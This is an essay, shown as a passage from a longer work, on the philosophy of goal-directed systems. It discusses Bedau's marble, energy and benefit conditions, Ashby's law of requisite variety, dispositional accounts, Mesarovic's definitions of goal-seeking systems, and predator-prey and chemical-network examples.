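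Bedau concludes that a system's internal causal dynamics don't determine whether it is goal-directed. The failure of six conditions can't establish that, because a seventh might work, and he refers to another of his papers for a general argument. His treatment of indirect causes also resembles the old argument that adding one grain of sand never makes a heap. The traffic on the bridge makes the pendulum more complicated without helping it return, so a defender of complexity can say it is the wrong kind of complexity. Bedau concentrates on outward behaviour, and deals with accounts based on internal structure, such as negative feedback loops, in a note saying that similar conclusions apply. The example of the two rooms supports a firmer conclusion about behaviour. The temperature changes identically in both, so no condition on how it changes can include the room with the thermostat and exclude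 the one with the tank, although a condition on what is inside the rooms might.

### Does a goal take energy?

In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues required purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object supplies its own energy. That energy may have come from outside earlier, as when somebody charges a torpedo's battery in port. Their example of passive behaviour is a thrown object, so the rolling marble is presumably passive too.

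Their other example of passive behaviour is a soaring bird, which controls energy that remains outside it. This makes it hard to require that a goal-directed system have its own energy source, because an albatross gliding back to its nest looks purposeful. Sailing, which Busseniers and colleagues count as goal-directed, raises the same problem. The bird and the sailor supply the energy for steering, but some yachts steer themselves with a wind vane. When the boat swings off course, the wind turns the vane, and the vane moves the rudder, without a motor or a battery. If such a yacht is keeping to a course, a goal-directed system doesn't need its own energy source even for steering. Rosenblueth and Wiener had already dropped the requirement by 1950, when they accepted passive purposeful behaviour.

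Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), makes the energy requirement part of the goal instead. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, which lasts only while energy flows through the system. Plasticity and persistence then follow from the system's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which it reaches the attractor. The energy condition excludes the marble, which can lie at the bottom of its bowl forever without using energy. A mammal in a cold wood can't stay at 37 °C without food. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* makes a similar distinction. A stable system returns to its equilibrium without any work, while a goal-directed one has to intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

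The room with the tank is a problem for this account. Left alone, the street, the room and the water would all reach the same temperature. The room stays at 18 °C only because heat keeps flowing into it from the tank and out through the walls, at the same 1.8 degrees an hour that the heater supplies in the other room. The two rooms are equally far from thermodynamic equilibrium. A pendulum clock also passes the test. Its falling weight keeps the pendulum moving and restores its normal swing after a nudge, yet the clock was the 1943 paper's example of an orderly machine with no purpose.

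The difficulty also arises in real systems. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) notes that a damped pendulum could be described as desiring to come to rest, and calls instead for a system that is open and driven by its environment. A fluid with a temperature difference across it is such a system. Heat passes through it by conduction until the difference exceeds a certain size, when the fluid starts to circulate and carries the heat away faster. If the pendulum has a desire only in a figurative sense, it is hard to see why the fluid would have one in a more literal sense.

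A supporter of the energy condition can reply that it was never meant to be sufficient, or can emphasize the word "intervene", since a thermostat intervenes, unlike a tank of water. The distinction based on intervening may well be right, but then the two rooms differ because only one has a controller, and energy plays no part in the distinction.

Another objection is that the condition excludes too much. Lenia is a simulated grid of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 1. At every step, each cell's number rises or falls according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Some starting patterns produce compact blobs that keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, hid patches of the grid from four of these "creatures", so nearby cells calculated their averages from the visible cells alone. They ran each creature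 in ten environments, starting it in 360 different directions.

Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from the hidden patches, which could destroy them, although nobody had designed this behavior. The fourth usually died when it met a patch. A creature's shape is an attractor, but its heading is free to change, so when a patch disturbs one side, the creature may regain its shape and end up facing another way. Large turns happened only after long recoveries from severe distortion.

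Lenia has no obvious energy variable, so Heylighen's condition excludes its creatures. Cool and colleagues would rather put the creatures on a continuum with living things at one end and the ball in the bowl at the other. They quote Heylighen as excluding the ball because it doesn't show what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness. That makes energy flow necessary by definition, because Heylighen adds the condition to match this intuition about the ball. Still, Lenia is a weak counterexample, because whether its creatures have goals is in dispute, and Cool and colleagues themselves call the behaviour only "perhaps goal-directed".

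### Does somebody have to benefit?

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. To test the idea, he describes two cases in which the marble rolls exactly as before but provides a benefit. In one, a creature keeps its balance with the help of an organ consisting of a marble-like object in a bowl. (Bedau made the creature up, but many invertebrates have a similar organ, the statocyst, in which a mineral grain presses on sensory hairs.) In the other, somebody puts a marble and bowl on a surface to check how stable it is. In both cases, the marble has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau denies that the larger system's complexity makes the difference, since a complicated solar system could also contain something like a marble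 in a bowl without anything having a goal.

He uses "benefit" to mean that something promotes interests the plant itself has, whatever anyone else thinks of them. Water benefits a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water, but the water doesn't benefit the whirlpool, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Requiring benefit therefore excludes the whirlpool, which the energy condition lets in.

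The marble organ supports less than Bedau needs, however. It shows that usefulness can give a thing a function, but a thing can have a function without having a goal, as a paperweight does. The goal of keeping its balance belongs to the creature, and the marble contributes to it as a thermometer contributes to the control of a room's temperature. Benefit isn't sufficient either, as Bedau says himself. Rain running downhill into a lake is good for the trout that live there, but the rain isn't trying to reach them. In a note, he also relaxes the condition to require only that an appropriate person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. A torpedo that does nobody any good can still qualify, but an observer would have to know its history to tell whether it does.

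The best defence of Bedau is that he offers only a necessary condition, and that the cases people agree on fit it well. If he is right, goal-directedness depends partly on a benefit, which isn't a component. No list of parts could then define a goal-directed system, although a list might still correctly describe what every such system contains.

### Does the system have to maintain itself?

An organism's actions help keep it alive, so the thing that acts is also the thing that benefits. Some theorists think this is the real difference between an organism and a marble. Barandiaran and Rama treat self-maintenance as an organism's overall goal, to which its other goals contribute. They argue that a goal can't be just an attractor, because if it were, the primary goal of every living thing would be to die.

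They also point out that goals go away once an organism has satisfied them. Someone who is thirsty drinks and then does something else. So they require that behaviour begin in relation to a goal, that the system be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to other means on the way, and that the outcome affect what the system does next. Success leads to another goal, and failure leads to another attempt or to giving up. The marble only compensates for disturbances, but a thermostat doesn't do much more, which is a problem for this account.

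*A Matter of Time* defines goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards viability, or roughly, activity that favours the system's continued existence. It argues that recovery from disturbances is too permissive a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. But a candle flame also helps to maintain itself, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Excluding the flame requires a further condition, for instance that the system produce the structures that keep it going. A cell meets this condition because it makes its own membrane and enzymes, but a flame doesn't because it doesn't make its wick.

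This stronger condition excludes the marble, the whirlpool, the flame and both rooms. It also excludes the torpedo and the cruise control, which are among the least disputed examples in the field. A torpedo still has to find the ship even if its goal comes from its makers, as defenders of the condition usually reply. Self-maintenance is a plausible account of what makes a goal an organism's own, but it is necessary for every goal-directed system only if we define goal-directedness to include it.

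Even among organisms, it isn't obvious what has to be maintained. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* points out that supporters of this approach sometimes identify an organism's goal with its existence in general, and sometimes with the particular conditions that keep it in existence. A tadpole that turns into a frog serves its goal if the goal is to stay alive, but abandons it if the goal is to preserve its organisation as a tadpole. Busseniers and colleagues add that some goals are independent of survival or go against it. Barandiaran and Rama can explain some of these because they think a web of habits, like a body, can maintain itself, so a smoker's habit may persist at the expense of the lungs. It is harder to say what a salmon maintains when it swims upriver to spawn and die.

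The choice of system also matters. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* argues that something that can maintain and reproduce itself only as part of a larger whole is a poor candidate for goal-directedness. By that criterion, the kidneys and muscles in Nagel's standard example would be parts of a goal-directed mammal rather than a goal-directed system themselves.

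### Accepting the marble

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, think the marble should never have been a problem. They hold that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger physical structure, or field, that guides it. A food gradient guides a bacterium, a ship's noise guides a torpedo, and gravity guides a ball in a funnel. They call the ball "to some degree teleological", but not a ball in a tight-fitting tube, because it has no room to stray and recover. They consider plasticity and persistence typical signs of goal-directedness, not its definition.

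Nagel objected that this approach would make nearly every process goal-directed, and the term would become superfluous. That doesn't follow if goal-directedness comes in degrees. Every object has a mass, and the concept is useful because masses differ. Bedau makes the better objection that we would attribute the wrong goal to a faulty system. A thermostat with a bad sensor might hold a room at 12 °C, and judging by the behavioural signs, 12 °C would be its goal. Babcock and McShea can reply that the signs aren't a definition, but then they need another way to say what the thermostat's goal is.

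Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree also requires a scale, and Cool and colleagues say it remains open whether the shape of a system's basin of attraction could provide one. Any scale based only on how the temperature recovers would give the room with the thermostat and the room with the tank the same score. Someone willing to count the marble as goal-directed can accept that result, but anyone who thinks the thermostat makes a difference has to explain what it does that a tank of water doesn't.

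## Must there be disturbances?

A system can be goal-directed even if nothing disturbs it. A homing torpedo fired straight at an anchored ship in calm water is still a homing torpedo, though nothing disturbs it on the way. The working definition of a goal-directed system seems to require disturbances, because it mentions changes that would otherwise keep the system from its goal. But the claim that disturbances are necessary could mean that they must be possible, or only that nobody can tell whether a system is goal-directed until something disturbs it.

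### Sommerhoff's common cause

Conant and Ashby's set of disturbances, *D*, comes from Gerd Sommerhoff, who wanted to explain what makes an action fit its circumstances. If a pheasant veers left and the hunter swings the gun left, the action fits, but it would fit just as well on that one occasion if the hunter had swung left for no reason.

Sommerhoff's solution, in 1950, was to look for a common cause. The bird's flight when the hunter first sees it affects both where the bird will be a second later and, through the hunter's eyes, where the gun will point. Sommerhoff called this common cause the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common". If the gun would also have pointed to the right place for flights the bird never made, the aim is "directively correlated" with the bird's position, with respect to hitting the bird. The hunter who swings left for no reason fails this test, because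 a bird that veered right would have escaped.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who became a leading cybernetician, identified the coenetic variable with his own *D*, the disturbance. He replaced Sommerhoff's environment with a table that gives the outcome for each combination of a disturbance and a response. (Mesarovic's uncertainty set has a similar role.) The name "disturbance" is a little misleading because it suggests interference, and a common cause needn't interfere with anything. The values of *D* in Conant and Ashby's example include the hunter's posture when the bird appears, although that posture is just a starting position.

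### The law of requisite variety

Suppose the heated room has lost its thermostat, and every evening somebody sets the heater by hand to low or high. Low adds 1 degree an hour and high adds 1.6. With the same walls as before, the room settles 10 degrees above the outside temperature on low and 16 degrees above on high. Suppose also that there are six kinds of weather.

| Outside (°C) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
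|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room on low (°C) | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Room on high (°C) | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 |

Choosing the low setting on the three milder nights and the high setting on the three colder ones leaves three possible room temperatures: 20, 18 and 16 °C. No policy can leave fewer. With six kinds of weather and two settings, at least one setting must be used for three or more kinds of weather. Neither row of the table contains the same temperature twice, so that setting alone produces at least three temperatures.

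The same argument works for any numbers. With $n$ disturbances and $m$ responses, at least $n/m$ outcomes remain, provided that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. The variety of a set is the number of different things in it, usually expressed as a logarithm to base 2, which turns the division into a subtraction:

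$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R$$

Here $V_O$, $V_D$ and $V_R$ are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. In the example, $V_D = \log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ and $V_R = \log_2 2 = 1$, so $V_O$ is at least 1.58, which is $\log_2 3$.

The law gives only a minimum, and a controller may do worse. If the high setting added 1.5 degrees an hour instead of 1.6, the room would settle at 19, 17 or 15 °C on the three colder nights, and there would be six temperatures again. Heylighen and Joslyn conclude from the law that we should always try to maximise a system's internal variety, so that it is ready for whatever happens, but extra responses help only if they suit the disturbances.

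Whether three temperatures are too many depends on the goal. Two settings are enough if anything from 16 to 20 °C will do, but the heater needs six if the goal is exactly 20 °C. The law also doesn't depend on which outcomes are good, so a heating system that kept the room at 5 °C in all weather would have the least possible variety of outcomes.

There is also a version that allows for how often each disturbance occurs. It uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If a variable $X$ takes its values with probabilities $p_1, p_2$ and so on, its entropy is $H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. This is zero when one value is certain and highest when all the values are equally likely. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, who hope to extend the law to quantum systems, write it as

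$$H(O) \geq H(D) - H(R) + H(R \mid D)$$

$H(O)$, $H(D)$ and $H(R)$ are the entropies of the outcome, the disturbance and the response. $H(R \mid D)$ is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known, and it is zero if the controller always responds to the same disturbance in the same way.

The proof takes three steps. Learning the response can't, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so $H(O) \geq H(O \mid R)$. By the proviso, once we know the response, the outcome is as uncertain as the disturbance, so $H(O \mid R) = H(D \mid R)$. Finally, the total uncertainty about the disturbance and the response is the same whichever we learn first, so $H(D) + H(R \mid D) = H(R) + H(D \mid R)$. Solving this equation for $H(D \mid R)$ and substituting the result into the inequality gives the law.

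Because of the last term, having two settings doesn't by itself lower the minimum. Suppose that the six kinds of weather are equally likely, and that the tenant chooses low or high by tossing a coin. Then $H(R)$ and $H(R \mid D)$ are both 1 and cancel out, so the minimum is 2.58, the same as for a heater with a single setting. The actual entropy of the room's temperature is about 3.1, so the coin makes the temperature less predictable. The minimum falls by $H(R) - H(R \mid D)$, the information that the responses carry about the weather. That information could come from an outdoor sensor, as in feedforward, or from the room itself.

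### What the walls can do

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's principle "a limited tautology" and denies that it is a generally applicable law. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he held that the law did not depend on experiment. It is a theorem about tables, and it can be useful even if it is a tautology in that sense. The more serious criticism is that the law is limited, because the proviso does not hold in many real systems.

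If we remove the heater and connect the room to the large tank of water at 20 °C again, the room settles at $18 + 0.1\,T_{out}$. The six kinds of weather then give 19, 18.8, 18.6, 18.4, 18.2 and 18 °C, which round to only two temperatures, 19 and 18 °C. With no controller there is only one "response", so the law would require six outcomes if it held without the proviso.

A good enough thermometer would still show six different temperatures, because the tank has brought them closer together without making any of them equal. Other buffers do make outcomes equal. If a rainwater tank has an overflow pipe, every storm heavy enough to fill the tank leaves the water at the level of the pipe.

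Ashby knew about such cases and extended the law to cover them. Heylighen and Joslyn give the extended version as

$$V(E) \geq V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where $E$ stands for the variables that the system has to keep within limits, and $K$ is the reduction in variety due to buffering. In the room with the tank, three kinds of weather share each temperature (to the nearest degree), so $K = \log_2 3$ and the minimum is two outcomes, which is what we found.

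The room with the thermostat has the same six temperatures as the room with the tank. The thermostat's reduction comes from $V(R)$, because the heater has a different output for each kind of weather, while the tank's comes from $K$. The extended law applies to both rooms, but only after we have decided what counts as the controller and what belongs to the thing controlled, so we can't use the law to decide whether the tank is a controller.

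The proviso is therefore an assumption about the controlled system, and a designer can sometimes change that system instead of the controller. Dewhurst warns that treating requisite variety as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss options. For example, a designer who considers only $V(R)$ might buy a heater with more settings when thicker walls would have been enough.

### A room where the weather never changes

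The law states what a controller needs if disturbances can occur, but not whether they must occur. If *D* has only one value, its variety is zero, and so is the minimum variety of the outcomes. One fixed action is then enough, provided that some action reaches the goal. Suppose it is always 0 °C outside. A heater that adds a constant 2 degrees an hour keeps the room at exactly 20 °C. It needs no thermometer, comparator or information.

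Whether this heater has 20 °C as its goal depends on the definition. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a controller is good if the outcome lies in the good set for every value of *D*. The heater meets this definition because *D* has only one value and the outcome is good for that value. A stone that nothing ever moves would also meet it, with staying where it is as its goal. Neither meets Sommerhoff's definition, which requires a correlation. Each variable in a correlation must take at least two values, and neither the weather nor the heater's output varies.

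Sommerhoff's definition seems closer to what most people mean, as a comparison with a second room shows. The second room has the original thermostat, set to 22.2 °C to make up for its usual shortfall, so it also settles at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. As long as the weather stays the same, the two rooms behave identically. But if the outside temperature fell to −10 °C, the room with the thermostat would settle at 19 °C and the other at 10 °C. Only the thermostat would keep its room warm despite a change in the weather, whether or not one ever happens.

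Whether disturbances must at least be possible depends on what "possible" means. Suppose the room is in a cave where, for geological reasons, the temperature can't change. The thermostat works exactly as it did before, and we can still say what it would do at −10 °C. So it meets the requirement, which is about how it would respond if the temperature changed.

Disturbances still matter as evidence. Someone who has only the temperature records from the cave can't tell which room has the thermostat. They could find out by causing a disturbance, such as bringing in a block of ice, or by taking the cover off the heater and looking at the wiring. Disturbances are the most convenient evidence, and they (or at least varied circumstances) are the only evidence available to anyone who, like Rosenblueth and Wiener, insists on judging purpose by behaviour alone.

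### Goals as dispositions

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and philosophers call properties like fragility dispositions. Tugby (2024) argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that goal-directedness may also be a disposition, and that philosophers trying to define it have met the same problems as those trying to define dispositions. Tugby is mainly concerned with systems that never reach their goals, such as Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole where no mouse ever appears. The comparison also applies to the thermostat in the cave, which reaches its goal but never has to correct for anything.

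On the simplest definition, the thermostat aims at 20 °C if it would keep the room near that temperature when the weather changed. The philosopher C. B. Martin showed the problem with such definitions by imagining a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if someone touched it. In Tugby's version, the cat's owner would produce some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Similarly, a landlord might have fitted our thermostat with a switch that turns it off in a hard frost. The thermostat is working normally now, but it wouldn't keep the room warm if a hard frost came.

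In 1997, David Lewis repaired the account by asking what would happen if the object kept the internal properties that underlie the disposition. A thermostat that stayed connected would keep the room warm, so the landlord's switch no longer matters. But some interference leaves the internal properties unchanged. Alexander Bird pointed out that a large enough pile of uranium is disposed to start a chain reaction even when boron rods are there to absorb the radiation. Likewise, a tenant who opened every window whenever it got cold would stop the room from warming but leave the thermostat unchanged.

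In other cases, the right thing would happen for the wrong reason. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile, but when struck makes a noise that annoys somebody nearby so much that they tear the dish apart. Similarly, the heater with a fixed output might have a neighbour who would turn it up in cold weather. This is less of a problem for goals than for fragility, because we can say that the heater and the neighbour together are a goal-directed system and the heater alone isn't.

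The obvious amendment to the definition is to add "if nothing gets in the way". Tugby objects that nobody could list everything that might get in the way, and that if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition becomes trivial, because it means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it.

This is a serious objection to a general definition, but it doesn't affect claims about particular systems. Someone might claim, for example, that with the windows shut and the power on, a particular thermostat keeps the room between 19 and 21 °C in any weather from −10 to 10 °C. That claim is neither trivial nor circular, and it could be false. Tugby's own definition of persistence refers to disturbances "within a certain range". A list of the values of *D* also specifies which disturbances are covered, so in a theory of control, a set of disturbances may be less a component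 of the system than a statement of what the system can cope with.

Tugby prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real "power" of the system, which explains why the statements about what it would do are true. A power can exist without ever being exercised, so the account can accommodate untested systems and failed ones. But Tugby admits that if the required amount of flexibility and persistence is low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed, and the marble would qualify again. Tugby is also unsure whether the account can cover impossible goals, such as Hobbes's attempt to square the circle.

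Disturbances don't have to occur on either view. On both, the thermostat in the cave is goal-directed because of how it would respond to a change in the weather, even if the weather never changes.

### Can varied starting points replace disturbances?

The hunter's posture suggests that a system could count as goal-directed without facing any disturbances. It may be enough that the system reaches the same condition from many starting points (one form of plasticity), whether or not anything interferes with it later.

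For brief disturbances, the substitution works. Opening a window for a minute just gives the room a new starting temperature, as a flick gives the marble a new start. (This assumes that the temperature is all that matters about the room's condition. A controller with a memory might respond differently.)

Varying the starting point can't replace testing with a lasting disturbance. When the outside temperature is 0 °C, a heater that always adds 2 degrees an hour brings the room to 20 °C whether it starts at 5 °C or 35 °C, because a hot room loses heat faster than a cold one. If we vary only the starting temperature, this fixed heater does as well as the thermostat. But if the outside temperature falls to −10 °C and stays there, the room settles at 10 °C wherever it starts.

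The effect of the room's starting temperature fades because the room leaks heat. Perfectly insulated walls would protect the room from the weather, but they would also preserve that effect. A fixed dose of heat would then leave a different final temperature for each starting one, so the counting argument would apply to starting temperatures just as it does to weather. Six starting temperatures and two sizes of dose would leave at least three final temperatures.

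The substitution still works if the starting point includes the surroundings. If the starting point is the temperature both inside and outside the room, the fixed heater fails, because it reaches 20 °C from 5 °C inside and 0 °C outside, but not from 5 °C inside and −10 °C outside. A torpedo's starting point could likewise include the captain's plan for turning the ship. Any disturbance can be written into the initial conditions, and at least one later definition of regulation has no disturbance term. So a theory of goal-directed systems doesn't need a separate component for disturbances, but it does need more than one set of circumstances in which the system would reach its goal. These circumstances must differ enough that a system that always did the same thing would miss the goal in some of them.

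## Must there be a separate controller?

If a room stays warm when the weather turns cold, something, such as a heater, must make up for the extra heat that leaks out. Most authors go further and divide the system into a controller and the thing it controls. In *Semantic Control Systems*, Joslyn (1995) starts from a dictionary definition of control as restraining or directing something, and infers that control needs two systems, one that exercises it and one that is subject to it. Conant and Ashby include a regulator and a regulated system in their concept of regulation. Both approaches make the controller necessary by definition. Mesarovic's definition looks more promising, because it starts from an undivided system and then gives the conditions for dividing it.

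### Mesarovic's definition

Mesarovic defines a system as a relation between inputs and outputs. For simplicity, he treats it as a function $S$, so that each input gives one output. In the heated room, the input $x$ is the outside temperature, the output $y$ is the temperature at which the room settles, and $S(x) = 18 + 0.1x$.

A goal consists of a performance function $G$, a tolerance function $T$ and a satisfaction relation $R$. $G$ gives a value to each input together with its output. $T$ gives the value to compare it with, which may depend on the circumstances. $R$ is the set of pairs of values that count as satisfactory. For the room, let $G$ be the number of degrees by which the temperature misses 20 °C, let $T$ be 3 degrees in all weather, and let $R$ accept any miss no larger than the tolerance. (A lenient tenant might let $T$ rise to 5 degrees in a hard frost.)

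A system is goal-seeking in the open-loop sense if it meets the goal for every input. The room qualifies because it settles between 17 and 19 °C at any outside temperature from −10 to 10 °C. The room warmed by a tank of water has the same $S$, so it qualifies too.

The feedback sense requires a split. There must be a set of actions $m$, a process $P$ and a decision-maker $D$ such that

$$y = P(m, x) \quad \text{and} \quad m = D(x, y)$$

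hold together exactly when $y = S(x)$. In the heated room, $m$ is the heater's output. Each degree an hour raises the settled temperature by 10 °C, so $P(m, x) = x + 10m$. The thermostat is $D(x, y) = 0.9(20 - y)$, which ignores $x$. When it is 0 °C outside and 18 °C inside, $D$ gives an output of 1.8, and with that output $P$ gives 18 °C, as it should.

$D$ must also solve a decision problem. It can select the action but not the circumstances. The circumstances it has to allow for form the uncertainty set $U$, and an action solves the problem if it meets the goal in all of them. For example, a heater output of 1.8 keeps the room within 3 degrees of 20 °C at any outside temperature from −1 to 5 °C. That output solves the problem if the forecast is 0 to 4 °C, but not if the temperature might drop to −5 °C. Mesarovic mentions prediction as a way to narrow the set. A thermostat doesn't predict,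 so it fits the definition only if we narrow the set to the weather that actually occurs.

The definition also requires $D$ to solve its problem only for a model of the process, and the model need not match $P$. If an installer programs a heater for a room with thick walls and puts it in a room with thin ones, the room may never get above 12 °C, but the heater still solves its problem in the model. This makes sense if a system can pursue a goal it never reaches. Fricks (1967), in *Structural Problems in Organization Theory*, a paper from the same research group, says that a goal-seeking system only has to try to achieve its goal.

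### A shed with a perfect controller

Every system meets the definition unless someone restricts the goals and the splits. One example is an unheated shed that is always as warm as the outside air, so that $S(x) = x$.

1. Let the satisfaction relation accept every pair of values. Any temperature then meets the goal, and the shed is goal-seeking in the open-loop sense.
2. Let "do nothing" be the only action, and let $D$ select it whatever the input and output are.
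3. Let $P$ be the whole shed, so that $P(\text{do nothing}, x) = S(x)$. The equation for $D$ always holds, and the equation for $P$ is just $y = S(x)$, so together they reproduce the shed.
4. Let the model of the process be $P$ itself. Doing nothing meets the goal in all weather, so $D$ solves its decision problem even with no forecast.

The shed is therefore also goal-seeking in the feedback sense. The steps use no facts about sheds, so they work for every function $S$, including one that describes a stone or a stopped clock.

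Requiring that the goal rule something out and that $D$ have more than one action does not solve the problem. Suppose the goal is for the shed to match the outside air temperature exactly. Let the actions be all possible temperatures, with $D(x, y) = x$ and $P(m, x) = m$. The "decision-maker" outputs the outside temperature, and the "process" sets the shed to that temperature. The goal excludes every temperature but one, the action varies with the weather, and any other action would miss the goal, so the shed formally has a perfect controller.

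This $D$ and this $P$ don't correspond to anything in the shed, so nobody could take $D$ out and fit a different one. To exclude the shed, the definition would have to restrict what counts as a part, which it can't do because it refers only to functions. Mesarovic therefore assumes the controller rather than deriving it. That is enough for his purposes, because his reasons for using the goal-seeking description are technical.

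Fricks's paper illustrates those reasons with the executive committee in a computer simulation of a firm. Each quarter the committee compares the forecast profit with the average of several earlier quarters. If the forecast falls short, it makes the next adjustment on a list and compares again. It starts by cutting the standard costs of two manufacturing departments, then raises the sales forecasts of products that have been selling less, then lowers the prices of the two products with the highest margins. The fourth adjustment is to lower the profit target.

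Fricks points out that a list of the committee's output for every input would be unwieldy and would not reveal how the committee works. A much shorter description has one unit that prepares plans and a decision-maker that sends them back until one is good enough. The simulation is a single procedure, though, and Fricks decides where to divide it. The unit that prepares the plans also calculates the target, which is the average past profit, so the controlled part works out the standard that the decision-maker applies to it. Another analyst could reasonably have assigned that calculation to the decision-maker.

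*Mesarovician Abstract Learning Systems* (Cody, 2021) uses a later definition from the same tradition. A goal relation assigns a value to the system's inputs and outputs, and a seeking relation uses that value to select an internal control parameter. Cody adds that these two relations cannot be composed to form the whole system. This restriction still doesn't exclude the shed. If the goal relation always assigns the same value and the seeking relation always selects the same parameter, the two don't determine the shed's temperature, so they can't be composed to form the shed.

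### Something has to vary

Joslyn comes closer to a derivation. Adapting a definition from the psychologist Richard Marken, Joslyn counts a variable as controlled if it stays stable in spite of changes that should have altered it. Joslyn rejects the weaker definition, on which whatever limits a system controls it, because a valley would then control the ball that rolls into it and control systems would be "omnipresent". Joslyn argues that a system with a variable controlled in the stronger sense must have two parts, one that stays stable and one that varies to cancel the disturbance.

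Proving that $m$ must vary is the easy half. It must vary for the same reason that a heater with one fixed output can't hold a room at exactly 20 °C in two kinds of weather. The proof assumes that the disturbance can affect the outcome, so Joslyn excludes a ball fixed to an immovable pedestal and any other system that its environment can't influence.

But $m$ is a quantity, and it can vary without belonging to a separate part. In the room with the tank, $m$ is the flow of heat from the water, which rises in cold weather just as the heater's output does. For the second half of the argument, Joslyn relies on Mesarovic's 1964 theorem that, with some exceptions, a relation among three or more variables can't be broken down into relations between two. The theorem is a reason to include an internal state in the description, alongside the input and the output, but not to think that the state and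 the outcome belong to different objects.

Joslyn also groups the same components in three ways. If we group the regulator with the controlled variable, we see a heated house holding its temperature against the weather. If we group the weather with the room's temperature and ignore the regulator, the room seems to regulate itself, because it stays comfortable for no visible reason. If we group the weather with the regulator, we see a stimulus and a response, with more heat on colder days. Joslyn regards these as complementary views of one system. The room's temperature is physically out in the world, but Joslyn counts it as internal to the control system because the loop acts on the temperature that the thermometer registers.

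### Hares, lynxes and plankton

The thermostat is clearly the controller in the heated room, but other systems have no obvious candidate. Busseniers and colleagues want to explain how agents could arise from chemistry, so they can't begin by assuming an agent that triggers actions. They give predators and prey as an example of negative feedback that emerges naturally. More lynxes leave fewer hares, and with fewer hares to eat, the number of lynxes falls.

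This feedback keeps the populations at fixed levels only under some conditions. In the simplest model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, the two populations go up and down in a regular cycle. If an epidemic kills half the hares, both populations move to a new cycle and stay there, although their long-run averages don't change. If the hares also limit their own numbers, say by running short of grass, the cycles can die away, and both populations then return to steady levels after a disturbance.

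Ecologists often call the predator the controller, but *The Reality of Constraint and the Illusion of Control in Ecological Networks* (2025) objects that influence runs both ways, since the prey feed the predator that reduces their numbers. If every such influence counted as control, each species in a food web would be both controller and controlled, and the concept would be useless. A keystone species, one with an unusually large effect on its community, is not clearly a better candidate, because its role depends on the rest of the web. The ecologist Robert Paine found that starfish were keystone predators in some rocky-shore communities and not in others.

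The paper concludes that ecosystems regulate themselves without a central controller. Part of its evidence is a comparison between a composite plankton web, with 21 nodes and 69 links, and 500 random networks of the same size. The web differed markedly from the random networks in how many nodes limited their own growth and in several small patterns of links. This is good evidence that the web's structure isn't random, but weaker evidence of regulation, because a structure can be far from random without keeping anything near a goal.

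By 1979, ecologists were debating whether a goal-directed system needs a separate controller. That year, Engelberg and Boyarsky denied that ecosystems are cybernetic. According to *La metáfora cibernética y los ecosistemas*, they reserved the term for systems with information loops that regulate the whole. Patten and Odum (1981) argued in *The Cybernetic Nature of Ecosystems* that ecosystems are cybernetic. Both sides could agree that lynxes starve when hares are scarce but disagree about whether starvation counts as receiving information.

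### A reaction network with a steady level

A chemical network is a clearer case, because we can write down everything that happens in it. One that Busseniers and colleagues analyse has three substances, $a$, $b$ and $x$, and four reactions. We chose the rate constants here to make the arithmetic easy.

| Reaction | Rate |
|---|---|
| $a$ turns into $b$ | $2a$ |
| $b$ turns into $a$ | $b$ |
| $a$ destroys $x$ and survives | $ax$ |
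| $b$ produces $x$ and survives | $3b$ |

The first two reactions only convert $a$ and $b$ into each other, so the total amount of the two never changes. They balance when $b = 2a$. The amount of $x$ changes at the rate $3b - ax$, which then becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 6a - ax = a(6 - x)$$

So $x$ settles at 6, however much $a$ there is. With ten times as much $a$ and $b$, it gets there ten times as fast. If someone removes half of the $x$, it climbs back to 6. If someone pours in extra $a$, $x$ dips while $a$ and $b$ rebalance, and then recovers. But the level does depend on the rate constants. If warmer conditions changed the last rate from $3b$ to $4b$, $x$ would settle at 8.

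It is hard to identify a separate controller in this network, even though the network keeps a condition despite disturbances to the amount of any of its substances. $a$ and $b$ act on $x$, but $x$ has no effect on them, so a controller made up of $a$ and $b$ would never respond to what it controls. If $x$ doubles, $a$ and $b$ stay as they were, and $x$ falls because $a$ meets it more often. We could instead call the reaction that destroys $x$ the controller, but that reaction is also part of the process.

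For each substance in a reaction network, Busseniers and colleagues treat the reactions that consume it as perturbations and the reactions that produce it as actions. The conversion of $a$ into $b$ is therefore a perturbation for $a$ and an action for $b$. No part of the network is a controller for the whole network.

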